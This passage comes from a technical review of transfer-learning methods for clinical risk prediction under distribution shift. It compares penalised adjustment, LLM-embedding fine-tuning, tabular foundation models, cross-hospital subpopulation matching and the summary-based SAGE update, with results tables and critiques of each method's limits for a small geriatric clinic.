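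The study probably underestimates the target-only model's performance. The researchers fitted it without a penalty, which is a poor way to fit 14 predictors to few cases. Its AUC also fell from 0.781 with no shift to 0.766 with all three shifts, although its training records came from the same population both times. This is probably because they calculated the minimum sample size from the mixed population, where higher prevalence and stronger effects reduce the number of records needed, so the model had less data in the shifted scenarios.

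An application to real patients gave similar results. The researchers predicted cardiac arrest within 90 days of a heart attack for patients in Lund, Sweden, using 6,718 local records and 159,903 from other Swedish centres. The model fitted only to the Lund records had the lowest AUC and the worst calibration slope. Swedish centres follow common guidelines and have similar patients, so this was an easy case for using records from elsewhere.

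### Separate diagnoses in intensive care

Xu, Maity and Dubin (2025), in *Diagnosis-based mortality prediction for intensive care unit patients via transfer learning*, tested the penalised adjustment on 50,380 patients from more than 200 American hospitals. They divided the patients into 17 diagnosis groups, with between 31 and 1,363 deaths each. For each group they compared a separate model, a model for all patients, and the model for all patients plus a penalised adjustment. They built each version with both logistic regression and XGBoost.

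| Group | Method | Separate AUC | All patients | All patients, adjusted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "ARF" (75 deaths) | Logistic regression | 0.81 | 0.84 | 0.84 |
| "ARF" (75 deaths) | XGBoost | 0.83 | 0.86 | 0.86 |
| Sepsis (1,363 deaths) | Logistic regression | 0.83 | 0.83 | 0.84 |
| Sepsis (1,363 deaths) | XGBoost | 0.85 | 0.84 | 0.85 |

The first group resembles the clinic's situation, because three-fold cross-validation left about 50 deaths for fitting. The separate models were clearly worse there, and the adjustment did not improve the AUC. With the adjustment, the logistic regression's area under the precision-recall curve, which measures how well a model concentrates the deaths among its highest scores, fell from 0.44 to 0.35, and its standard deviation across the folds doubled. In the sepsis group, which had 18 times as many deaths, the separate models were no longer worse.

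The researchers think the adjustment brought no improvement because the general model already ranked patients well. They simulated a target group of 200 patients and a source group of 1,800. Two of the ten features had opposite effects in the two groups. The adjustment clearly raised the AUC when the other eight features were weak predictors, but hardly at all when they were strong.

Adjusted models were generally better calibrated than the general model. Some or all of this improvement could come from recalibration alone, because the researchers recalibrated the adjusted models within each diagnosis group but the general model only across all patients.

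*Structured Transfer Learning for Survival Risk Stratification in Data-Sparse Clinical Cohorts* (2026) also found that simply pooling a small cohort with a larger one helped inconsistently, as did applying the larger cohort's model unchanged. The paper's method, which lets the small cohort's effects differ from the shared ones, improved predictions.

### Fine-tuning on 32 labels

Fine-tuning takes a neural network trained on source data and trains it briefly on target records. A low learning rate and few steps keep its parameters near their starting values, much as a penalty on changing them does.

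In *LLM Embeddings Improve Test-time Adaptation to Tabular Y|X-Shifts*, Zeng, Liu and colleagues (2024) combined this with a language model's general knowledge. They wrote each row of a table as text, in the form "The [feature name] is [value]", and used a language model to convert the text into an embedding of 4,096 numbers. They trained a small neural network on the embeddings of 20,000 records from one US state, fine-tuned it on 32 labelled records from another, and used 32 more to choose the settings. A deployer copying the method would need all 64 labels.

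Three census tasks (income, moving house and public health insurance) gave 7,650 pairs of states, compared with 169 in WhyShift. The researchers measured performance by F1, which combines sensitivity and positive predictive value, and averaged it over the two outcomes. On the insurance task, fine-tuning raised F1 by an average of 1.2 points across all 2,550 pairs and 5.4 points in the 500 pairs where the relation between features and outcome had changed most. In those 500 pairs, the fine-tuned network scored 2.2 points higher than XGBoost, whereas embeddings without fine-tuning had given no improvement. On the income task, fine-tuning helped only marginally.

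The fine-tuning method mattered less than how the researchers used the labels. Updating the whole network and updating only small added matrices (low-rank adaptation, or LoRA) gave similar results. On the insurance and moving tasks, using 32 labels for tuning and 32 for choosing settings clearly beat using all 64 to choose settings.

Zeng and colleagues explain the trade-off with an older theoretical bound. If target records make up a share s of the data and get a share t of the total weight, the part of the bound due to chance is proportional to

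√(t²/s + (1 − t)²/(1 − s))

and the part due to differences between the populations is proportional to 1 − t. With older people at 5% of the records, raising their weight from 5% to 50% multiplies the first part by 2.3 and nearly halves the second. Training on them alone removes the second part but multiplies the first by 4.5.

The gains may not carry over to screening. Among 32 randomly chosen patients at the clinic, only about three would have the disease, and at 2% prevalence there would often be none. The F1 score also depends on the threshold, so part of the gain may come from a general rise or fall in the predicted risks. Recalibration could achieve the same shift, but the comparison didn't include it. For the suicide-attempt score, refitting on 250 labels did worse than correcting the intercept.

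### Tabular foundation models

A tabular foundation model such as TabPFN makes predictions from a set of labelled records called the context. A deployer can adapt the model by changing these records, without retraining it.

In the tests by Zeng and colleagues, the version of TabPFN available at the time and the language model GPT-4o mini both did worse than the fine-tuned network. TabPFN had 1,024 source records in its context and no target records, while GPT-4o mini had 32 target records and no source records, so the tests do not show how a tabular model would do with both kinds.

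TabPFN has changed a great deal since, but *Empirical Evaluation of Out-Of-Distribution Performance of Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) notes that developers still build such models assuming that training and test records come from the same distribution. *When to Trust a PFN* (2026) examined TabPFN 2.5 and a rival, TabICL 2, on 14 datasets with a distribution shift, and found that the loss of accuracy ranged from negligible to catastrophic.

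One remedy is to include shifts in the pretraining data. Helli, Schnurr and colleagues (2024), in *Drift-Resilient TabPFN*, pretrained a version of TabPFN on millions of artificial datasets whose underlying relations changed over time. On 18 test datasets, its AUC on later periods was 0.832, compared with 0.786 for the strongest alternative. The model needs records labelled by period to learn the direction of change, and a single shift from younger to older patients does not provide a sequence of periods.

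Kim and colleagues' October 2026 method instead adapts an existing model after pretraining. It sorts the training records into clusters within each outcome, then retrains the small part of the network that sets how much each labelled record counts in a prediction. The retraining aims to reduce the loss in the worst cluster and changes 8,320 parameters, or 0.016% of the model. In their simulation, records from a typical minority patient's own group rose from 23% to 56% of the weight in that patient's prediction.

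The table shows accuracy in the worst group, averaged over five standard datasets and over three transfers of an income model between US states.

| Model | Five datasets, before | After | State transfers, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TabPFN-3 | 47.9% | 72.6% | 64.2% | 68.3% |
| TabPFN-3.5 | 49.3% | 71.5% | 64.3% | 71.5% |
| EXAONE | 47.7% | 69.5% | 64.2% | 70.4% |
| TabFM | 48.5% | 66.5% | 64.4% | 66.6% |
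| Causilo | 48.6% | 63.6% | 64.3% | 68.2% |

Before adaptation, these recent models did no better on the transfers than XGBoost, at 64.3%. Ordinary fine-tuning of TabPFN-3 hardly helped (48.0% and 64.3%). Accuracy depended mainly on the training objective. On the five datasets, it was 67–73% with the worst-cluster objective, whichever part of the network the researchers retrained, and 45–49% with the ordinary objective.

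Some of this gain may again come from a change of threshold. The researchers defined each group by an attribute and the outcome together, such as men with high incomes, so accuracy in a group is the sensitivity or specificity for people with that attribute. Raising or lowering all the predicted risks can improve the lower of the two while worsening the other. Consistent with this, the adaptation lowered worst-group accuracy from 72% to 66% in the transfer from Massachusetts to Michigan, where the unadapted model's accuracy had been most even across groups. The method uses no target labels, so a clinic would still have to recalibrate the adapted model and check its AUC among older patients.

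### Borrowing from similar patients at other hospitals

If several hospitals can share patient-level data, a small one can borrow records from patients who resemble its own instead of from whole hospitals. Liu, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Targeted learning via probabilistic subpopulation matching*, developed a method for this, motivated by predicting long COVID in children. They assume that every hospital treats the same few hidden types of patient in different proportions.

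1. A mixture model sorts the patients of all hospitals into types by their earlier illnesses, and gives each patient a probability of belonging to each type.
2. For each type, a penalised regression predicts the outcome from all hospitals' records, weighted by these probabilities. The outcomes also help to update the probabilities, and the two calculations alternate until the results settle.
3. A second penalised regression, on the target hospital's records alone, corrects each type's coefficients.

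The predicted risk for a new patient is the average of the types' risks, weighted by the patient's chance of belonging to each type. If a child has a 70% chance of belonging to a type with a 20% risk and a 30% chance of belonging to one with a 5% risk, the predicted risk is 15.5%.

The method keeps data from source hospitals that many other approaches would drop for differing too much from the target. Dropping a hospital loses a lot of data when there are only a handful of hospitals with thousands of patients each. In simulations, the new method predicted more accurately than standard transfer learning and than a model fitted to the target hospital alone.

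One part of the bound on the coefficients' error shrinks as the total number of records across all hospitals grows. Other parts grow with errors in sorting patients into types and with differences between hospitals in how features affect patients of the same type. The target hospital's own records reduce this last part only slowly. The method also requires that the analyst know the number of types and that the types have clearly different coefficients. It further assumes that, once a patient's type is known, earlier illnesses carry no more information about the outcome or the other predictors. That is hard to believe for a geriatric clinic, where kidney disease, for example, affects blood markers directly.

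### Updating from published summaries

Sometimes the clinic can't get individual records from its target population but has a report that gives the number of people in each subgroup and their averages for the outcome and some features. *Summary-powered prediction under distribution shift* (Zhang and Rothenhäusler, 2026) describes SAGE, a method for updating a model with such a report.

In a logistic regression, each record's contribution to the loss gradient for a coefficient is the predicted risk minus the outcome, multiplied by the feature's value. After the model is trained on the source records, these contributions average zero across those records, but they generally would not in the target population. SAGE estimates the target average in three steps.

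1. Regress the source records' pulls on subgroup membership, and on the features and outcome within each subgroup.
2. Multiply the resulting coefficients by the differences between the published target averages and the source ones.
3. Move the model's coefficients by a fraction g of the full correction that this average pull implies.

The fraction is

g = (1/n_s + v) / (1/n_s + v + 1/n_t)

where n_s and n_t are the numbers of people behind the source data and the report, and v is the strength of the shift. SAGE estimates v by comparing the differences between the two sets of averages with what chance would produce. Suppose n_s is 10,000 and n_t is 500. If the differences are no larger than chance, v is zero and g is about 5%, so the model hardly moves. If their squares average twice the expected size, v is 0.0021 and g is 52%.

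The researchers predicted blood lead levels in US survey data, applying models to surveys taken at least ten years after the training data. They trained on 1,000 individual records and used averages by race from the later survey. The table shows the mean squared error when those averages were based on 800 people and on only ten.

| Method | 800 people | 10 people |
|---|---|---|
| Source model unchanged | 0.107 | 0.107 |
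| Entropy balancing | 0.087 | 0.095 |
| Full correction (g = 1) | 0.074 | 0.088 |
| SAGE | 0.074 | 0.085 |

Entropy balancing reweights the source records so that their averages match the published ones, then refits the model. In large samples, this is equivalent to the full correction, which adjusts too much when the published averages are noisy.

SAGE also improved sales forecasts for nine shops based on one shop's detailed records, although entropy balancing matched or beat it in three of the nine. When the researchers moved a neural network for hospital payments from California to seven Midwestern states, SAGE cut the error by 26–39% in three states and made almost no difference in two.

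All three outcomes were quantities, so the evidence doesn't yet cover yes-or-no outcomes such as whether a patient has a disease. The formula for g assumes that the two populations differ in many small, random ways, but a clinic for people over 70 differs from the source in one large, systematic way. The update is a single step based on the model's behaviour near its starting point, so it becomes less accurate the further the coefficients have to move. The last two problems should be smaller if the clinic starts from a model that already includes age and suitable interactions, and uses the report to correct for differences between its own patients and other people over 70.
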